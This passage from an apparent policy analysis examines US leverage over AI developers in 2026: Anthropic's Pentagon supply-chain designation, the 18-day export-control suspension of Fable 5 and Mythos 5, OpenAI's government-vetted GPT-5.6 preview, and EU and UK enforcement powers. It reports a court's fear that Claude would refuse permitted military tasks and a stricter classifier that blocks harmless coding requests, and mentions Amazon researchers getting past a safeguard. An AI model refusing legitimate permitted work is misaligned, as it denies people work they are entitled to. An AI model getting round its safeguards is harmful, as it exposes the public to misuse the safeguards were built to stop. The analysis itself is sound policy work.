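Officials can also ask a company to wait, as they asked OpenAI to do with GPT-5.6. There is then no order for a court to review, and the request's force depends on what the company expects to happen if it refuses. After June, companies had reason to expect consequences. At a July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a company's models if it stayed out of the order's review, and that the industry now knew this (S&P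 Global, 2026). He also told the committee that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licensing decision, does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

This testimony is the best public evidence that a company could be penalized for declining the voluntary review. The executive order does not require companies to take part, but the official who approves export controls told Congress what might happen to a company that did not. Constitutional law determines when such a warning becomes unlawful coercion.

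The Pentagon put a different kind of pressure on Anthropic through procurement. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Anthropic says that two months later the Pentagon insisted on having the Claude models for "all lawful uses". The company says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The talks failed, and on 4 March 2026 the Pentagon notified Anthropic that it was a "supply chain risk", a label the government had traditionally kept for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

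The label bars contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work, but it does not delay a release. It may also be narrower than it sounds. Government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and even to write software for a defence system under a general licence, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

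Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that there were two designations under two statutes. The courts have divided over them. A federal judge in California suspended one on 26 March and struck it down in August, finding that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to pause the other while it heard the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the Pentagon's control of its AI supply during a war, as MeriTalk reported.

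On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the military considered necessary and the contract permitted. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the statute depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motives. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three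 major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision on rehearing by that date, so the designation stayed in force.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and could afford the consequences. Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million in one year, that would have been less than half a percent of Anthropic's annual revenue by May 2026, though lost business with contractors would add to the damage. At the pace of the Pentagon dispute, a court would have ruled too late to affect the June suspension, which lasted 18 days. The California judge acted 22 days after the Pentagon's notice, and the appeals court took more than six months.

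### Brussels and London

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks, test their models against attack and report incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU.

But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to put a model on sale. The Commission mostly acts after a release, when the company is already earning money and customers would notice a withdrawal. Before requiring any measure, it can open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer, and can then make the promises the company makes there binding. Like the American negotiations, this one takes place under threat, but a statute defines the threat and the result can become a formal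 decision.

A company with worldwide turnover of $47 billion could be fined up to 3% of it, or about $1.4 billion. The Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the fine for a fast-growing company would be based on much less than its current sales. A developer can also keep its model out of Europe and sell it everywhere else while the argument continues. An American company cannot avoid American export controls in a comparable way, because it cannot easily move its staff and computers, and wilful violations are crimes.

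UK AISI has no means of stopping a model's release, even if it finds a dangerous flaw. The select committee wanted a new regulator to fill this gap. The institute can influence a release by finding problems that the company itself wants to fix, but this gives Britain little leverage over a company that disagrees.

### What delay costs a developer

In May 2026 Anthropic stated that its recent revenue, scaled up to a full year, was more than $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. If the June suspension had stopped all of Anthropic's sales for 18 days, the company would have lost at most about $2.3 billion.

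Other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, so the suspension did not stop all sales. If the two suspended models accounted for 10% of sales, the loss was about $232 million. The true share is unknown, so the table shows how the loss varies with it, both for the 18 days of the suspension and for the 30 days that the executive order allows for a review.

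| Share of sales that stops | 18 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.3 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 25% | $580 million | $970 million |
| 10% | $232 million | $386 million |

The immediate loss was probably near the bottom of this range or below it. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, so few customers had come to depend on it. Many customers could go back to an older Claude model and keep paying Anthropic, and some sales were only delayed. Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because a company that isn't serving a model can use the computers for something else.

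Some of the harm to a developer doesn't appear in sales figures. The letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's own best models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading AI companies at up to 70%. Customers who lose a product overnight may also hesitate to build on the next one.

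These estimates can be used in the formula from bargaining theory, which caps a concession at the chance of delay times the cost of that delay. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue sees a 50% chance of a 30-day delay to models that account for 10% of its sales. It would give up at most about $193 million, or 0.4% of a year's revenue, to avoid the delay. That is modest for such a company but exceeds the cost of many things officials ask for. Letting government evaluators test a model takes staff time and computing power and carries a small risk of leaks. Officials could therefore expect even a weak threat of delay to win them testing access, but not a promise to abandon a whole line of products.

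The harm a delay does to a developer also depends on its competitors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, put the median time that a model stays in the lead at about seven weeks. A delay of 18 days would use up more than a third of that time and a delay of 30 days about three-fifths, if the model's rivals kept to their own schedules. A model held back for long enough might never lead at all. But if officials delayed every developer's model by the same 30 days, the models would come out in the same order and each company would lose much less. A delay does the most damage when it applies to one company alone, as it does under an "is informed" letter.

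Competitors moved quickly in June. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the letter and advertised that anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. A Japanese company promoted its model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, treat these launches as a response to them. Training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so Z.ai can have changed little more than its timing and advertising. The launches still gave worried foreign customers alternatives.

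Anthropic kept growing, which is the main objection to all this. Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that its revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, up by more than a third since May. The company was evidently not close to ruin, but this growth doesn't show that the suspension cost it little, because nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown otherwise. Both models had also been back on sale for about a month by the end of July, so a run rate based on July sales would leave out any revenue lost in June.

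The objection is stronger against the idea that a short delay leaves a developer desperate. Anthropic had other products, fast growth and customers who came back. Google and Microsoft earn most of their money outside frontier models and could wait longer than Anthropic or OpenAI. A young company with a single model and little cash would be much more exposed. Legion, a customer that used Fable 5, claimed in its lawsuit that every day without the model eroded its ability to survive. It had reason to stress the harm because it was seeking an urgent court order, but its case illustrates that a delay also harms customers, who have no part in the talks.

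### What delay costs a government

A government that holds back a model with strong cyber skills keeps it from both attackers and defenders. The executive order requires officials to help agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate. Delay leaves these organisations with weaker tools, while criminals may be using similar models from elsewhere.

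The agencies are also customers. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and had to start removing it a year later, during a war. When a government depends on a few suppliers, a dispute with one makes it more dependent on the others.

Trump's order promises not to "stifle" American AI companies with burdensome regulation, and many officials believe that any pause in the United States helps Chinese developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser think this belief is wrong, since China requires a security assessment before a model reaches the public. Whether or not the belief is right, officials who fear falling behind will be in more of a hurry to settle. Rozenshtein observed that the government signalled in June that it wanted to end the dispute quickly, since a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry.

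None of these harms has a dollar figure, so they can't be compared directly with the developer's lost sales. But the government can often reduce the harm to itself while the developer keeps losing sales. Two weeks after the June letter, Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, Mayer Brown reported. An exemption like that restores the model to the organisations officials most want to protect while the mass market stays closed. This makes waiting easier for the government, which gives it more leverage than a complete ban would. The exemption doesn't repair trust among foreign customers or ease the worry about China.

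### Where the premises hold

Delay plausibly hurts the developer more than the US government when the developer is a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, whose revenue comes almost entirely from its models, but this is doubtful for Google or Microsoft. The claim is most plausible when officials delay only one company and exempt their own agencies from the delay. The evidence does not show that developers are always the more impatient side, since Anthropic's losses could have been anywhere from small to very large and the government also wanted a quick settlement.

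The US government's threat to delay a release is credible because it has already carried it out, and because BIS can act without other departments' approval. But officials maintained in June that the model was dangerous, so that episode is weak evidence that they would hold back a model they considered safe to win something unrelated. Doing so would expose them to the costs of delay and to a lawsuit over a power they may not have. The Commission's threat is credible against a developer that breaks the AI Act, though it would take longer to carry out and mostly applies to models already on sale. UK AISI can't make such a threat because it has no power to delay a release.

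An American company that sells access to a model over the internet has few good alternatives in the first weeks after an export-control letter. It can sell older models, and perhaps soon sell the new one to Americans only, but it can't expect a court to help in time. If a company publishes its model's weights, officials can put pressure on it beforehand, but they can't recall copies that people around the world have already downloaded. When bargaining with the European Commission, any American developer can fall back on its sales outside Europe.

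The three premises are therefore all true mainly when the US government, citing a security risk, holds back the newest model of a single American company that depends on selling access to it. Anthropic was in that situation in June 2026, and OpenAI was close to it, though it received a request instead of a letter.

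## Two releases negotiated under pressure in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each negotiated with the Trump administration over a model that was ready for customers. Anthropic refused a request to withdraw its model. Export controls then made the model unavailable for 18 days, and Anthropic restored it after adding a safeguard and making several promises. OpenAI agreed to start with a short list of customers and released its model more widely 13 days later.

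The fourth premise is that the developer concedes too much. Testing it requires working out what each company agreed to only because of the talks, and how much of that was justified by the model's dangers. Both are hard to establish because the public record consists mostly of company statements, officials' social media posts and anonymous remarks to reporters, and nearly everyone involved had an interest in how the dispute looked.

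### How Anthropic lost and regained its models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, went to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

Officials already had doubts about Anthropic's choice of partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked it to. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls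 before Fable 5 came out. If so, some officials wanted the controls before anyone had found the flaw that the administration later gave as its reason.

Anthropic told Axios that the government had explicitly approved the release (*They screwed us*, 2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company claimed only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they had not objected.

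On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so Amazon had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

The government and Anthropic describe 12 June differently. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he refused. A senior official told Politico that the government turned to export controls only as "a last resort", when hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate had failed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeated the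 remark. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and did not explain the threat.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone.

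In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before they ordered anything, and Anthropic kept it on sale. The threat failed, since officials had to carry it out. Anthropic had little basis for judging the threat, because the US government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The 90 minutes also left little time to build and test a fix for a problem that officials had not explained.

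Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks ended two days later with the controls still in place. Officials had first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. The Miami Herald described this as "an effectively zero-defect standard", under which Anthropic would patch every flaw and report its findings before release. Anthropic and independent researchers replied that no safeguard works against every possible request.

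When the talks resumed, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei kept a low profile, which reduced friction, according to sources cited in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The same sources said officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed the government's security concerns.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and to its own foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones.

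### What Anthropic did and promised

Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 then passes the request to an older model. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5's safeguards were already more cautious than those of any earlier Anthropic model, and many users already found the product too restrictive.

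The company also announced four commitments, which it described as a mix of existing work and new proposals without saying which were which. The table's division between the two is an inference from the rest of the announcement, the company's 12 June statement, and its 2024 testing agreement.

| Commitment | What Anthropic already did | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Gave officials major models before release; let them test Fable 5's safeguards before launch | Wider access to models and safeguards; its own staff to work beside government evaluators |
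| Information sharing | Published reports on misuse | Advance copies of those reports; prompt notice of serious safeguard failures; a part in the clearinghouse for software flaws created by the June order |
| Joint research | Worked with government partners on testing for nearly two years | Dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing power |
| Common standard | Called for compulsory testing of all developers | Work with officials and rivals on a voluntary standard, including a scale for rating safeguard failures |

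Most of the additions extend something Anthropic was already doing. They are also too vague for anyone to estimate their cost, because Anthropic did not specify how much computing power it would provide or how long before a release officials would get a model.

Lutnick described broader terms than Anthropic did. In his letter of 26 June he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If "releases" means that officials have a say over when future models come out, this is a larger concession than any on Anthropic's own list, but it may only mean that officials can test models first. Lutnick also wrote on social media that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in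 Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, 2026). A White House official later denied that the government approves releases.

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, reported that in the letter of 30 June Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". No statute requires Anthropic to keep these promises, but Lutnick can shut down its models and has said he may do so if it breaks them. He can therefore make the same threat again without finding a new flaw in the model.

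### How serious the problem was

Anthropic tested other models on the problems in Amazon's report and says several less capable ones, including one from OpenAI and one from a Chinese company, found the same software flaws. Amazon's most worrying result went beyond finding flaws, and Anthropic says every model it tried could reproduce it, including its small, cheap model, Haiku 4.5. A company source told Thomas and colleagues that the flaws were already known and that the software's owners had patched them earlier.

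Outside experts supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Anthropic had given her the report, presumably expecting her to be sympathetic. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Fable 5 posed no unique danger, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI*.

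People close to the government mostly criticised Anthropic's attitude. One told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that officials would never have acted if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic knew someone might get past the safeguards and released the model anyway. According to the Washington Examiner, Sacks complained that the company had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

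These complaints do not rebut Anthropic's test results, but officials also told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because none was more capable than Mythos. On this view, the modest results Amazon's researchers got matter little, because only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using a model with Mythos's abilities, and someone had got past one of those safeguards within two days. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a method that would unlock a wide range of those abilities. The two sides disagree about whether a small failure makes a large one likely, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not settle that question.

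Officials may also have had evidence that they did not publish. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the method, but Semafor could not find out why they suspected this. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. The concern stated in the June letter was that the models might reach foreign military intelligence.

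The settlement doesn't obviously address the risk of diversion. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said his department had reassessed that risk. But Fable 5 went back to users around the world, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that reporters could not learn what had changed to keep it from foreigners who shouldn't have it. Either the classifier reassured officials, or diversion was not their main worry.

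According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment applied to the old safeguards, the government's own testers disagreed with the reasoning behind the shutdown. CAISI has published nothing to confirm Anthropic's account.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan quoted him as saying that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology office. OpenAI had already shown officials its launch plans and what the model could do.

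The preview began two days later. OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and got feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI used milder wording than Altman's message, writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Altman's message suggests that officials could reject customers, which is a much bigger concession than telling officials who the customers are.

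OpenAI presented its compliance as voluntary but criticised the arrangement. It said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. The company said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That suggests it expected that refusing would delay the general release further, although it may also have wanted officials' goodwill while it helped them write the framework for future releases.

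OpenAI had its own safety reasons for a gradual start. Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models, was the company's strongest yet at cybersecurity. In testing, Sol found flaws in two web browsers but did not build a complete working attack without help, so it stayed below the "Critical" level in OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way of misusing a model, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

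OpenAI released the models widely on 9 July. CAISI had evaluated them by then, and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions, according to Quartz (2026). The 13-day wait nearly matched the two weeks of further human testing that OpenAI had planned before launch, as Roytburg and Nolan reported. If OpenAI would have finished that testing first anyway, the request delayed the wide release little, and the company's main concession was to let officials vet its first customers. But the whole delay was a concession if OpenAI would otherwise have sold the models to everyone on 26 June and kept testing.

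Critics objected more to the vetting than to the delay. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, described the process as an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules or limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had earlier called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". There are no published criteria and there is no appeal, so a company that officials leave off the list cannot find out why, and its competitors may get the model weeks earlier.

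The table compares the two cases.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Fix the safeguard or withdraw the model | Start with trusted partners, with approval customer by customer |
| Threat | A 90-minute deadline, then export controls with criminal and civil penalties | None on record, but Anthropic's models were still under export controls |
| Response | Refused the request; obeyed the order under protest | Agreed; objected in public to making the process permanent |
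| Length of delay | Fable 5: 18 days, after three days on sale. Mythos 5: 14 days for the first approved institutions | 13 days between the preview and the wider release |
| Concession | Stricter classifier; more access, reporting and joint research | Government vetting of the first customers; perhaps a later general release |

### Why the companies agreed

Some of Anthropic's promises matched what it wanted anyway. Two days before the shutdown, Amodei had called for compulsory testing that would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Even in its 12 June protest, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe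 models through a transparent process set out in law. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, thought Amodei had only himself to blame because of his "ridiculous fear mongering".

Governments do not seem to need a threat to get testing access. The UK's institute cannot delay a release, yet Anthropic let it and the US government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A promise to give American officials earlier and wider access is therefore weak evidence that the US government applied pressure.

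Anthropic had asked for a law that would bind every developer, but it got private terms that bind only Anthropic, and officials have not published the standard they applied. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had long wanted government oversight of dangerous models, and argued that the administration had created the worst version of it. The company's preferences don't explain the classifier either, since Anthropic had insisted that the behaviour in Amazon's report was harmless and then made its product less useful to block it.

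A real safety problem would explain the classifier, if officials were right to fear what might follow a small failure. It could also explain the delay. Transformer reported that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. If so, the delay was itself a precaution that gave agencies time to protect their systems before the public had the model. This fits with officials dropping their demand for perfect safeguards after two weeks, and it would also justify holding back GPT-5.6. The public record does not show which systems the agencies strengthened in that time.

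The shutdown also hurt defenders. The European Union received an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Officials concerned only with defending against cyberattacks would have had good reason to exempt allied governments from the start.

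The R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation, pointed out that the same method worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but no controls followed. It concluded that officials had singled out a company they disliked. Transformer found it hard to separate fear of the model from a wish to crush Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Hostility might explain why officials acted so quickly and harshly, but it doesn't explain why they settled within 18 days, or why they then asked OpenAI to hold back its model only a week after Altman had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit.

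The government had considerable leverage over Anthropic by the time serious talks began. The order had no expiry date, so the company could not know how many days of sales it would lose. The Atlantic Council called the order an "open-ended bargaining chip". If the two models brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, the ban cost the company about $13 million a day in sales. At that rate, a promise costing $100 million would have paid for itself by ending the ban about eight days sooner.

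Anthropic also had a stock-market listing to protect, which Bove (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* was a reason to appease the administration. Investors would worry about a company whose best products officials could switch off at any time. Anthropic's last funding round had valued it at $965 billion, so a 1% fall would have wiped out almost $10 billion, about four times the largest estimate of the sales it lost in June. OpenAI had also filed for a listing.

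The government got less than its leverage might have suggested. It began by asking for safeguards that nobody could bypass and settled for a fix to one reported method. Bove read the result as a return to the situation before the shutdown, with closer cooperation added. One reason the government settled for less may be that its opening demand was technically impossible to meet, however much pressure it applied. Officials also wanted a quick settlement.

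Leverage is still the best explanation for the stricter classifier, which Anthropic thought unnecessary, and for the vetting of OpenAI's customers, which OpenAI disliked. Whether these measures were excessive depends on how dangerous the models were. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the classifier was stricter than safety required, though for users this means only an occasional refusal during programming work. The 18 days without the model did far more harm, but they were not a concession, because Anthropic never agreed to them. Officials may have overreacted to the danger in June and still gained little in the negotiation that followed.

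### Whether the shutdown made OpenAI comply

The limited release of GPT-5.6 seems to show a government gaining credibility by carrying out a threat. OpenAI agreed to the limits while Anthropic's models were still under export controls. Someone familiar with the June dispute had predicted to Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House," and Wingrove and Metz presented OpenAI's decision as an effect of the pressure on Anthropic.

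The strongest evidence for a link is an administration official's warning, quoted by Axios on 13 June, that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Thirteen days later, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with the April version of Mythos on one test of cyberattack skills. If OpenAI's executives had read the Axios story, they knew that officials were likely to apply this requirement to their model.

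OpenAI might have complied anyway. It had been working with the administration on the June order and had previewed its plans voluntarily. Its safety team wanted a phased release, and a short wait did relatively little harm to a company with several models on sale. According to Stan, the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, so there is no earlier case for comparison. The export-control chief's testimony about having "tools" for companies that stay out of the review came in July, after OpenAI had agreed, so it cannot have influenced the decision.

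OpenAI's launch plans from before 12 June would help settle whether the shutdown influenced its decision to limit the release. If OpenAI was already planning a limited preview, the shutdown changed little beyond the government's role in choosing customers. If it was planning a full release on 26 June, it changed its mind during the two weeks when its main rival, Anthropic, was losing sales. Messages between executives could then show whether they mentioned Anthropic when making the decision.

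In Anthropic's case, the most useful documents would be the terms each side proposed between 14 and 30 June. The company had been working with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the executive order, so it may have offered some of its four commitments before the shutdown, and any it had offered by 11 June were not concessions to the threat. Publishing Amazon's report and CAISI's test results would also let independent researchers check whether weaker models could do the same, and whether the old safeguard was likely to fail more seriously.

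Even with those documents, two cases could show that delay sometimes wins concessions, but not how often. Both involved the same administration, the same month and the same kind of danger, and both companies were preparing to sell shares. If OpenAI was reacting to what had happened to Anthropic, the two cases also can't count as independent evidence of a pattern.

These two cases are probably also unusual. Reporters tend to hear about negotiations that go wrong, while most contacts between CAISI and developers stay private. The public would not know if companies routinely gave up more than they should have in those private talks, or gave up nothing.

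## What gives developers leverage over governments

Three weeks before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, President Trump called off the signing of an order on frontier AI, reportedly after talking to technology executives. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30. In this case, the industry seems to have put pressure on the government.

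Developers arguably do usually have leverage over governments. Officials can't test a model before release unless its developer supplies it, and they need the developer's engineers to help them write workable rules. A company that dislikes a country's rules can also refuse to sign them or withhold its products from that country. This leverage doesn't depend on legal powers, and developers use much of it in private, so it attracts less attention than a government's export-control letter.

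### How 90 days became 30

Anthropic's Mythos convinced many officials in April 2026 that they needed to see such models early, but they disagreed about how to do so. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. Drafts of the executive order were milder than Hassett's idea. Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described one on 8 May that required no government approval for any model.

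The White House planned to sign the order on 21 May. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked draft, which invited developers to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published a day before the planned signing, had instead described the period as at least 90 days.

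*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

Accounts of who changed Trump's mind rely mostly on unnamed sources. They agree most about David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March. Sacks reportedly warned the president that voluntary review would slow releases and could later become compulsory. Kahn adds that Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and indicated he would not oppose it.

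The reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg influenced Trump are weaker. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and the Washington Post reported that their calls helped persuade him not to sign the order. Musk called this false and wrote that the president spoke to him only after declining to sign. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Meta said Zuckerberg's conversation also came after that decision. Nobody has published evidence that settles whether the calls came before or after it.

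Trump may have needed little persuading. One source told Axios that he "just hates regulation", and Gizmodo cites reports that he cancelled because the top chief executives could not attend. No report describes a developer threatening to do anything if he signed. If the callers did sway him, it was because they could reach a president able to undo weeks of negotiation on his own, and because their argument about China made delay look more harmful to the United States, which in bargaining theory means they made the government more impatient.

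According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order within two weeks. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that an order could not be put off forever. Trump approved it on 1 June, once he felt enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

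Judging by the two texts, the industry's allies won little after the cancellation except a shorter period. A source told Axios, in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), that Sacks had secured the shorter period and a voluntary framework, and that he and a White House colleague had pushed for the clause ruling out compulsory licences. But the May draft was already voluntary and already contained that clause, so if Sacks won those points, he won them before the signing fell through. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found only two notable differences between the versions: the cut to 30 days and a role for the Commerce secretary in the consultations.

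Some companies had asked for 14 days. Thirty days is about four-fifths of the way from 90 to 14, which looks like a clear win for them. But 90 and 14 may both have been opening positions that nobody expected to keep.

For a developer with Anthropic's May revenue and a new model that accounts for 10% of sales, a 90-day wait would postpone about $1.16 billion of sales, three times as much as a 30-day wait. Sacks thought the real cost would be close to zero. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes him calling the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases". His view is plausible for a company that already spends a month on final tests before its first partners get the model.

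There was also a practical argument for a shorter period. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, 90-day reviews would have overlapped, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the staff for them. The government has not said how long its tests take. If they take three weeks, the cut removed only waiting time that served no safety purpose, but if they take two months, it was a concession to developers that left the public less protected.

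CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concludes from the episode that leading technology executives hold "an astonishing sway" over the executive branch. CSIS also notes that most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies. The industry had considerable influence, but on this occasion used it to shorten a review that companies could decline anyway.

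The administration also faced pressure to demand more of developers. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives urged the president to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The administration could have used that support to ask developers for more than voluntary review, but chose not to.

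Developers won the argument over the order, but this gave them little protection because it did not change the export powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

### The framework companies could edit but not keep

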